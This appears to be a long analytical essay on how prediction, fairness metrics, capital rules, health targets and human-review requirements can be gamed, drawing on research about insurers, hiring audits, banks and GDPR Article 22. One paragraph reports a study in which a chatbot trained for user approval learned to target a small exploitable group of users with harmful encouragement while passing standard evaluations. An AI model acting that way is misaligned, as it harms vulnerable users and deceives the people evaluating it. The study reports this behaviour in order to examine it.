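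Suppose the insurer refuses 10,000 patients with a 2% chance of appealing and 10,000 with a 90% chance, and that 1,000 of the refusals in each group are wrongful. If appeals succeed 95% of the time against wrongful refusals and never against correct ones, the records will contain 19 reversals in the first group and 855 in the second. A model trained on those records will rate refusals in the second group as 45 times as likely to be reversed, although the two groups have the same error rate. If the insurer uses the model to decide which files to reopen, and corrects every wrongful refusal in the second group, reversals fall by 98%, from 874 to 19, but wrongful refusals fall only by half, from 2,000 to 1,000.

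This is a version of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues named in 2017. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of a court that can learn whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge grants bail. Because the judge chooses whom to release, the cases with known outcomes are an unrepresentative sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same problem arises wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. In the insurer's case, patients do some of the selecting by deciding whether to appeal.

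If the insurer knew how likely each mistake was to come to light, it could correct the figures. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls this probability a propensity score and gives the example of a disease that doctors record only in people who seek treatment, a decision that depends partly on their finances. Here the propensity is p × w, or 0.019 for the first group and 0.855 for the second. Dividing the 19 and 855 reversals by these propensities gives 1,000 mistakes in each group. But the insurer can't work out the propensity from reversals alone, because the records look the same whether a group rarely complains or is rarely wronged. Somebody has to review refusals that nobody appealed, for instance a random sample of them.

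Better statistics only partly solve this problem. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data contain everything that influenced the earlier decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of person has some chance of being observed. A group in which nobody ever appeals would violate the second assumption. If the decision-maker also knew things that the data leave out, its method can only narrow the answer to a range, and only for some measures of error.

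Training a chatbot to win approval can teach it to target a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made 2% of them approve when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour and the other 98% approve when it gave sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to behave properly with the rest, even when the user descriptions did not say that the 2% were gullible.

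Williams and colleagues then ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original. Testers who average over all users can easily miss harm to one person in fifty. The experiment had no real users, and the chatbot was trained to win approval rather than avoid appeals. Still, the researchers rewarded only approval, and the chatbot learned to single out the exploitable users although nobody had instructed it to.

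### When the people being scored adapt

The examples so far treat patients as passive. Research on strategic classification instead studies people who change their behaviour to get a better score. In the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change facts about themselves, at a cost. Jury wants to classify people by what they were like before the changes.

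Their opening example is a school that selects children by the number of books at home, which predicts success in class. Suppose a place is worth $2,000 to a family, a book costs $20, and the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. If it announces that cut-off, any family will buy up to 99 books to reach it, so a child with only two books at home can get in. If the school announces a cut-off of 200 instead, families with 101 or more will buy the rest and families with 100 or fewer won't. The school gets the children it wanted, but many of their families have spent money on books that go unread.

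Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. For general cost structures, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

The later paper *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a decision-maker who can check facts as well as choose the rule. In its example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which lowers their payoff by 0.6, or cheat by inflating a statement of assets, which lowers it by 0.2 in effort. Getting caught lowers it by a further 2. If the lender detects 5% of false statements, the expected loss from cheating is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant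 cheats. At a detection rate of 40%, the expected loss is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

The same logic applies to the insurer's formula with the roles reversed, because here the insurer may cheat and the patient's appeal can expose it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's applicant picks whichever fact is easiest to fake after allowing for the risk of detection, and an insurer with a good forecast can pick patients in much the same way. In their model, behaviour depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, so a severe penalty can make up for rare checks. But they cap the penalty, as statutes and limited liability do in practice, and a cap would probably rule out the $516,000 penalty needed to protect the quiet patient.

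Patients might also respond strategically. With a $5,000 penalty, the insurer does better by paying if it estimates the chance of an appeal at more than about 68%. A patient who knew this could have a lawyer write to the insurer on the first day to raise that estimate. The insurer would then make the correct decision, since it owes the care, but the patients most likely to send such a letter are those who know how claims work and can afford a lawyer.

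### When a prediction changes the outcome

Performative prediction is the broader idea that acting on a forecast changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. A forecast may also make itself true, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, or make itself false, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicted would be empty.

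Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Ordinarily, a developer looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model in use, which gives two standards for judging a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never provide evidence against them even when a much better model exists.

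Suppose patients like the bus driver need 37 days, but the insurer follows the 16-day forecast and stops paying on day 16, so they all go home. The insurer's records then show stays of 16 days, and a model retrained on them predicts 16 days again. If the forecast had been 12 or 20 days, the retrained model would have repeated that number instead. A regulator who checked only whether the predicted stays matched the recorded ones would find nothing wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a similar result, that forecasts can agree with the outcomes they bring about, on average and within many subgroups, while having the largest possible error by the standard of performative optimality.

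Retraining can also correct a forecast. Suppose a quarter of these patients find the money to stay for the full 37 days, and the insurer records when they leave. After the first round the average stay is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 37, or about 21 days. If the insurer retrains on that average and moves the cut-off each time, the forecast reaches about 32 days after five rounds and keeps approaching 37. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves more generally that if part of what a model predicts doesn't depend on the model, repeated retraining, with suitable technical restraints, converges towards that part. This helps the insurer only if its records include the patients who stayed on. If the records end when payment ends, they will still show every stay as 16 days.

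Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change their own data. Strategic classification is the narrower case in which people deliberately adjust to a rule. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), strategic classification models what each person wants, whereas performative prediction mostly assumes that the data shift smoothly as the model changes. The bus driver's case fits only the broader idea, because a patient who goes home when the money stops isn't trying to influence a score.

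Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a firm to profit from prediction. It can learn how people already behave, or it can steer them towards behaviour that suits it better. An insurer is learning when it forecasts p and steering when it lowers p by making appeals more tiresome. With a $5,000 penalty, each percentage-point reduction in p is worth $147.50 to the insurer per wrongful refusal. Learning and steering can reinforce each other. Furth-Matzkin cites evidence that people complain mainly when they expect to succeed, so if an insurer gives curt replies to patients it predicts will rarely appeal, they may expect less from an appeal and make even fewer, which would confirm the forecast. In the models that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, a firm's power to steer grows if it can tailor its predictions to individuals and disappears if customers can switch to a perfect substitute,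 but a patient recovering from a broken hip in a nursing home can hardly change insurers that week.

### Weak forecasts, legal risk and early correction

It may be hard to predict who will appeal, because people's circumstances change. For example, a relative who knows the system may turn up in the second week. There is little public evidence on how accurate such predictions are. *Who's Likely to sue?* (Wu, Calmasini and Xu, 2018), a student project, found that the best predictor of a lawsuit over a small-business insurance claim was the delay between the incident and the report of it, but that is weak evidence about patients.

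However, an insurer can profit from a forecast that is only slightly better than chance. In the example with a $15,000 penalty and equal numbers of both kinds of patient, an insurer that refuses everyone it labels as quiet makes money if more than about 55% of its labels are right, compared with the 50% it would get by tossing a coin. A $40,000 penalty raises this threshold to about 79%, so heavy penalties offer some protection against crude sorting.

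Prediction also matters less where hardly anyone appeals, as the evidence from US health insurers suggests. If every patient had a 2% chance of appealing, an insurer would gain by refusing all of them, without predicting who would appeal. The argument about prediction applies best where enough people used to appeal that insurers were careful with everyone.

An insurer that targeted quiet patients might also break the law or attract bad publicity, but much of the legal risk depends on the same p. In the United States, policyholders can sue an insurer for handling their claims in bad faith. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, writes that courts have mainly asked whether the insurer wrongly denied or delayed benefits, which leaves a gap where it refused a claim without meaningful human review or an adequate explanation. Even when the refusal itself is unlawful, somebody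 has to sue, and a patient who won't fill in an appeal form is unlikely to hire a lawyer, so damages have largely the same effect as a larger F.

A scandal, by contrast, could cost the insurer money whether or not the patient complained. When the penalty is $5,000, an expected loss from scandal of more than $9,705 per wrongful refusal would protect even the quiet patient. Managers and engineers involved in a deliberate scheme might talk, but if the pattern came from training on appeal records, there may be no instruction for anyone to leak. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from its results, but here they would have to reassess refusals that nobody had challenged.

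Insurers can also use the same forecasts to correct mistakes sooner, and the industry mostly recommends them for that purpose. Milliman's *The ultimate guide to predictive analytics in pc insurance claims* presents early warning of a lawsuit as a chance to resolve the claim quickly. *The Claims Moment of Truth*, from the software vendor Guidewire, recommends that insurers give claims with a high predicted risk to a senior adjuster, who phones the claimant within a day. Neither document suggests refusing more claims from people who are expected to stay quiet, and a claimant who gets a prompt and fair answer is better off.

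The senior adjuster's time goes to the people most likely to cause trouble, and in Guidewire's account the alternative to the phone call is a form letter in week three. An insurer that wanted to correct mistakes generally would need to forecast mistakes, including the ones nobody reports. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a comparable system in Wisconsin that warns schools which pupils may drop out. If schools act on the warnings successfully, fewer of those pupils drop out, which makes some of the forecasts wrong. An insurer that used forecasts this way should likewise make fewer wrongful refusals among both quiet patients and likely appellants, though its appeal statistics would contain almost no information about the quiet patients.

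## Tests and thresholds that can be passed without changing the practice

Appeal figures provide little information about people who never appeal, so regulators often measure an operator's conduct directly. They set a threshold for a measure such as the ratio of women's to men's pass rates on a hiring test, the capital a bank holds against its loans, or the share of emergency patients a hospital sees within four hours.

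When a number like this fails to protect people, critics tend to call the failure gaming, but at least four different things can be happening. Take an invented rule that insurers must answer 90% of complaints within 30 days:

- Gaming: the insurer sends everyone a stock reply on day 29. It meets the target and resolves nothing.
- Scope avoidance: the insurer files most complaints as "enquiries", which the rule doesn't cover.
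- Non-compliance: the insurer answers late and breaks the rule.
- Weak enforcement: the regulator rarely checks, so the insurer can do any of these without consequences.

A better measure would help prevent gaming, and a wider definition would help prevent insurers from arranging to fall outside the rule. Neither would do much about an insurer that ignores the rule or a regulator that doesn't check for compliance.

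### The four-fifths rule in hiring

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American employment. It left unclear whether employers could use a test that passed members of some racial groups less often, if they gave it to every applicant and did not intend to discriminate. In 1978 the federal agencies responsible issued joint guidelines with a simple check that compares the groups' selection rates. If 50% of men and 40% of women pass a test, the ratio between the rates is 0.8, or four-fifths. The agencies would generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer would then have to validate the test by showing that it picks out people who can do the job.

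Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding where to look. Courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive, so an employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.8 or win one with a ratio below it. The ratio can also be misleading. A firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have appeared to disadvantage men. A process that selects 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, while one that selects 90% and 73% passes with 0.81, even though the gap between the groups is 17 percentage points rather than half a point.

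The four-fifths rule is meant to find tests that shut people out for no good reason, but the ratio of selection rates captures only part of that. If equal numbers of men and women applied, an employer could choose 50 men with an accurate test and 40 women by lottery. The ratio would be 0.8, which passes, but the most able women would have no better chance than the least able.

Employers can pass the check even more easily by lowering the pass mark. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. 20 men and 10 women score above 80, while 60 men and 50 women score above 50. With a pass mark of 80, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.5. With a pass mark of 50, it is 0.83, so the employer passes the check. If the employer then interviews only the 30 highest scorers, it will see the same 20 men and 10 women. Raghavan and Kim warn that an early screening tool can pass in this way while its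 rankings still influence later decisions.

Industrial psychologists have long calculated such ratios, but weighed them against other considerations when deciding whether to adjust or replace a test. A software developer can instead tell a computer to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths. This is the same kind of problem as the insurer's choice among four policies, with accuracy in place of profit. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) criticise popular fairness software for building in the rule without its legal nuances.

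### Vendors that build to the ratio

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied how companies that sell hiring tests deal with the four-fifths rule. They narrowed a list of 322 recruitment companies to 18 vendors whose software assessed applicants through methods such as questionnaires, video interviews and games. In April 2019 they searched the vendors' websites for claims about bias. Fifteen vendors at least mentioned bias, seven discussed compliance or adverse impact, and three (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the rule.

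These three followed roughly the same routine. They built a model, compared selection rates between groups, and if one group did badly, changed the model or the data and tested again. HireVue and pymetrics removed or gave less weight to the features most closely correlated with sex or race, and said this could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy.

The routine may do good. If a model lowers applicants' scores for a trait that is irrelevant to the job and more common among women, removing that trait from the model helps women without harming the employer. Employers also have a legal reason to look for such changes, because a plaintiff can win by showing that an equally effective and less discriminatory method was available.

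The guidelines require validation only if a test has an adverse impact. An employer whose model passes the ratio therefore has no legal duty to show that the test predicts anything about job performance. Raghavan and colleagues found no information about validation on 13 of the 18 websites, including those of HireVue and PredictiveHire. Clients may still demand evidence that a test works because they want good staff, but that is a commercial decision.

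The law also makes the vendors' task harder by banning what is, in theory, the best way to equalise selection rates. This is to rank each group separately and take the same share from the top of each, which preserves the order within each group. The US Employment Service used to report scores on its aptitude test as percentiles within ethnic groups, until Congress banned the practice in 1991. Vendors that discard features instead may lose information that would have helped to rank people within a group, and so may meet the same ratio with a worse test.

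Raghavan and colleagues read marketing material and had no access to the models, so they could not say whether any product treated applicants unfairly. They point out that vendors may do more than they publish, and that many of the companies aimed to offer something fairer than traditional hiring. They also had no earlier group of vendors, free of the four-fifths rule, to compare with these 18. Their evidence shows that some companies use the ratio as a design target, but not that validation has declined as a result.

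### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to publish such ratios if they use an automated tool to help choose among applicants. They must get an independent audit every year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and divides each by the rate of the most successful group. The law doesn't require any particular result. It was meant to let applicants avoid employers with poor figures, which would give employers a reason to use fairer tools.

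Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to a questionnaire and 30% to work experience. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it no longer has to get an audit, though most applicants would get the same result. Outsiders can't see the weights. The change resembles the insurer's "planning date".

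In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. They don't conclude from these low numbers that mass law-breaking took place, because an employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might have kept its audit private. They call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

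The study's sample was limited mostly to employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that employers posted were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

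Employers have good reason to keep poor results private, because a published ratio can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The city's fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers post selectively, but if employers do, the posted ratios will look good even when the tools in use are biased.

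### What the published ratios measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This percentage is much higher than the earlier nine ratios in 386, partly because it counts audits with any low ratio rather than individual ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios occurred at random at the earlier rate, about half of all reports that size would contain at least one.

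More seriously, many of the ratios may not reflect how the tools treat each group. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Suppose 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group are selected, compared with 50% of the group selected most often, giving a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 belonged to the first group and were rejected, its selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were selected instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

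Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

In 16% of the reports, auditors relied on test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when an employer has too few records for a statistically sound audit. Some of these audits gave fictitious applicants randomly generated scores. If every group's scores come from the same random range, about half of each group will score above the median and the ratios will be close to 1, whatever the tool's effect on real applicants. An employer that posts such an audit may satisfy the law even though nobody has examined its hiring.

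Real records can be nearly as uninformative. An employer may use an audit that pools data from several companies, even if few or none of the applicants applied there. For tools that produce scores, the auditor has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although the employer may interview only the top 5%. Those shares can be similar even if the tool favours one group near the top.

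Companies are also making the required tests easier to run. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software from their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, that adapts the firm's broader checks to the requirements of Local Law 144. They also warn of problems with the law's metrics and data. The software could let a small employer comply at reasonable cost, but it also makes it easy to buy only the tests the law requires.

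Nobody can yet say whether the audits are getting better or worse. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but most audits lacked a version number or anything else to show whether the tool had changed. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) note in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that vendors continually retrain their models and employers adjust their thresholds, whereas the law is written as if a tool stays the same for a year. An accurate audit can therefore be out of date within months.

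### One problem or seventeen

The city did little to catch employers that broke the law outright. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published report 2024-N-6 on the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues among the same companies.

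These were potential issues, and one company may have had several. Even so, if all 17 were real and the city noticed only one, the maximum fine of $1,500 a day would average about $88 a day per issue, and less for employers the city never reviewed.

The department mostly relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and didn't check whether the system was capturing them. Complaints could have been few because employers behaved well, applicants were uninformed or calls were lost. The department also made little use of technical help available from another city office.

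The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt were still advising employers not to assume that little visible enforcement meant low risk. Connecticut has since drawn on New York's law for one of its own, which takes effect in October 2027. It requires notices to applicants and employees but not bias audits.

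### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has even more control over its measurements than an employer does, because its own models produce the numbers regulators use. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Under a simple rule, a bank might need €8 of capital for every €100 it lends to companies, however risky the borrower is. The bank then has a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who pay more interest.

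Basel II, an international banking reform, tried to make capital requirements more sensitive to risk. Banks could use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default, and they needed less capital for loans that the models rated as safe. The cheapest way to comply was to produce low estimates. If a model reduced the requirement from €8 to €5, the bank could make the same loans with 37.5% less capital. Supervisors could see the estimate immediately but would learn the true risk only when borrowers defaulted.

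Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the reform with records of individual loans in Germany. Banks there adopted the model-based approach in stages, so loans under the new and old rules could be compared. The estimates banks used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With errors of that size, a bank that expected 150 defaults among 10,000 loans would see 200 to 250.

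Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than the others, but significantly lower risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital a bank needs. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they recognised the risk when setting prices even though they gave regulators low estimates of it.

The 2008 financial crisis could have made models built in good faith look too optimistic, but it would not easily explain why the two kinds of loan differed. Behn and colleagues also report, in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain. Honest mistakes shouldn't depend on the size of the reward. The study covers one country and one reform, and an average across banks doesn't prove that any particular bank acted deliberately.

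Behn and colleagues also found that, under the reform, large banks' capital requirements fell and these banks expanded at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the old approach. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, they write that the total credit risk of financial institutions rose, contrary to the reform's aim, and recommend simpler and more transparent rules. A flat charge would be harder to manipulate, but it would bring back the incentive to choose riskier borrowers, which the models were meant to remove.

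### English health targets

English health targets seem to have brought real improvements along with the gaming, whereas it is hard to find any benefit from the numbers in the hiring and banking cases. From 2001 the government gave hospital and ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run these services, yearly star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

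Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, and by early 2004 the official figure was about 5%. Long waits for planned operations also fell, and by more than in Wales, which had no star ratings. Health spending was rising in both countries, so money alone is a less likely explanation for the difference.

But the official figures are doubtful. The patient survey that Thomas and Uminsky cite put the share seen within four hours 21 percentage points below the official figure, a gap larger than the whole reported improvement of about 18 points. Some of the gap may have existed before the targets, and patients may misremember how long they waited. The improvement may still have been real, but the official figures alone can't establish how much faster treatment became.

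Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the trusts had "corrected" some of their response times to bring them under eight minutes. In some trusts, an implausible number of recorded times fell just inside the limit.

Changing a record to show a false time is non-compliance, and an inspector with access to the original log can detect it. Hospitals that kept patients queuing in ambulances were gaming the waiting-time target. The clock started only when a patient entered the emergency department, so these hospitals' records could be accurate. A patient in the queue might be worse off than one waiting in a slow department, and the ambulance couldn't answer another call.

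Bevan and Hood thought some of the improvement under the targets was probably real, but they couldn't tell how much of it gaming had cancelled out, because nobody had systematically checked the data.

### Which of these are Goodhart effects

The German banks come closest to a Goodhart effect, in which pressure to meet a measure makes it less informative. Their estimates of default risk were least reliable where a low estimate saved the most capital. As in Goodhart's own example from the 1970s, the problem appeared with a change of regime. However, Behn and colleagues compared two sets of rules rather than tracking one set over time. Their results show that pressure can make a measure less informative, but not that the effect grows over time.

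The ambulance response times are another example, since there is no medical reason for so many of them to fall just under eight minutes. Ambulances may still have become faster overall, so this cluster doesn't prove that the target did more harm than good.

The evidence on hiring vendors is weaker. Vendors design their models around the four-fifths ratio, and Goodhart's law predicts that this will make the ratio a poorer guide to whether a test is fair. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare tests with similar ratios, some designed to reach the ratio and some not, and check which ones predict job performance equally well for each group.

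Local Law 144 mostly failed for reasons other than Goodhart's law. The audits based on random numbers are a form of gaming, but they appeared within the law's first year and a half, which suggests that the test was badly designed rather than that it became less reliable over time. Selective posting, if it happens, is closer to a Goodhart effect, because published ratios become less representative when publication carries a legal risk. But most of the employers that answered Wright and colleagues had no ratio to manipulate, because they had decided that the law did not apply to them. A more accurate test of bias would not have changed their hiring.

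## Human review that does not change the decision

A regulator who distrusts ratios and percentages can require a person to review every case. The reviewer might notice something that no ratio would show, such as the death of a bus driver's spouse, but might also sign decisions they had no real chance to change.

### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically reach a different decision, and nominal if not. A reviewer needs information, authority and time to reach a different decision.

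Suppose the insurer's clinician sees only a one-page summary, which the software wrote from the same record that wrongly lists the spouse as living. The clinician could study the page for an hour without finding the mistake, because only the nursing notes or a phone call would reveal it.

A clinician can lack authority even when formally free to disagree with the software. Agreeing might take one click, while disagreeing takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval. Managers might also count how often each clinician disagrees. Former staff who handled cases for American Medicare insurers have described targets for staying close to a forecast.

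If a file takes 20 minutes to read, a clinician can read 24 in an eight-hour day. An insurer that assigns 100 files a day allows less than five minutes for each, so the clinician must either skim them all or sign 76 unread, and nobody can tell from the signatures which files were read properly.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight. Only seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, and none defined it precisely. Green identified three elements across the seven: reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. An operator can authorise reviewers to disagree, but ordering them to think independently is not enough. It can also give them enough time to do so, but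 a minimum time can itself become a target, as the ten-minute rule showed.

### The word "solely"

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. As the law scholar Mireille Hildebrandt explains in a 2022 review for the online journal Jotwell, the EU's data protection authorities read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on one of these exceptions has to provide safeguards, including human intervention.

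Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a day. Under a rule that restricts "solely" automated decisions, the lender needs one of the exceptions if no person is involved. If it pays a clerk to spend ten seconds confirming each refusal, which takes less than three hours a day, it can argue that the decisions are no longer "solely" automated. Green warns that such rules can encourage operators to add superficial review, because any nominal human involvement is enough to escape them by the letter of the law.

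Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires human oversight to be more than "just a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office has said that rubber-stamping doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. On this reading, Article 22 still applies to a lender's automated decision if a clerk only approves the system's output. But someone has to check whether the clerk does more than that, and the lender holds the records.

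Even when no one tries to evade it, Article 22's rule against solely automated decisions has no effect on many of the government systems that people most object to, because the judges and child-protection workers who use risk scores already make the final decision.

### Several stages and selected people

Even a careful reviewer may arrive too late or see only some of the cases. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) describes five complications that arise when a decision has several stages, some automated and some not.

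In selective automation, people review some cases and software decides the rest alone. Suppose an insurer decides 1,000 claims this way, with clinicians examining 900 thoroughly and software deciding the other 100. Human input looks adequate on average, but 100 people get none. The insurer could choose those 100 by predicting who is unlikely to appeal. An auditor who sampled 20 files at random would find about two that nobody had reviewed, and might mistake them for lapses unless the auditor also checked what the two patients had in common.

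An early automated step can also rule out an outcome before anybody looks. If software rejects 950 of 1,000 job applicants and a manager carefully interviews the other 50, the manager chooses whom to hire, but nobody has considered the 950 who were rejected. It is also unclear which step counts as the decision, since the employer could say that the software only sorts applications and the manager decides at the end.

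Binns and Veale also ask whether a decision is "significant" because of its possible effects or only its actual ones. Suppose software can approve a claim or pass it to a clinician, but cannot refuse it. An insurer could argue that the software has no significant effect on the people it approves and makes no decision about the rest. But if the clinician knows that the software did not approve a claim, this may count against the patient.

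Finally, Binns and Veale argue that attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. Hildebrandt gives the example of software that estimates how much somebody is willing to pay. The estimate may influence a decision about insurance, housing or credit, yet escape Article 22 because a person makes the final decision. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret the article clearly and consistently in many realistic cases. Their examples are stylised, so they show what the wording permits rather than how often operators take advantage of it.

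### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with one such arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The lender didn't know how the score worked, so the applicant couldn't get this explanation from either company.

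The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The ruling stops two firms from splitting a decision so that neither is responsible for it. It also brings an early automated step within Article 22 even if someone at the lender signs off on the final decision.

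The ruling leaves open how much reliance is "strong". SCHUFA responded that, according to most of its clients, its scores were important but not usually decisive on their own. That may be true, but clients also have a reason to say so, since it could keep them outside the ruling. A lender could add an income check that hardly ever changes the result and then describe the score as one factor among several. This resembles the New York employer that cuts the weight on its software from 40% to 33%, except that the court's test concerns how the lender behaves, so describing the score differently shouldn't be enough to avoid the ruling.

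A regulator could test a lender's claim that the score is only one factor by counting how often applicants with poor scores still get loans. The claim is hard to believe if the lender refuses 98 out of 100 of them, but if it refuses 60, the other factors probably matter. The regulator would need the lender's records, since SCHUFA knows the scores but not necessarily what happened to the applications.

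### Reviewers at Uber and Cigna

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which Uber had to prove that its reviewers made a difference. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that no human had meaningfully intervened. The court of appeal in Amsterdam agreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

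It was enough for the court that Uber could not show that its reviewers were able to decide otherwise. The court did not have to find that they were careless. This test is much harder to pass with a signature alone, because the operator has to produce evidence about the reviewer's position. The result for the fourth driver suggests that a court can apply the test case by case instead of ruling against a whole system.

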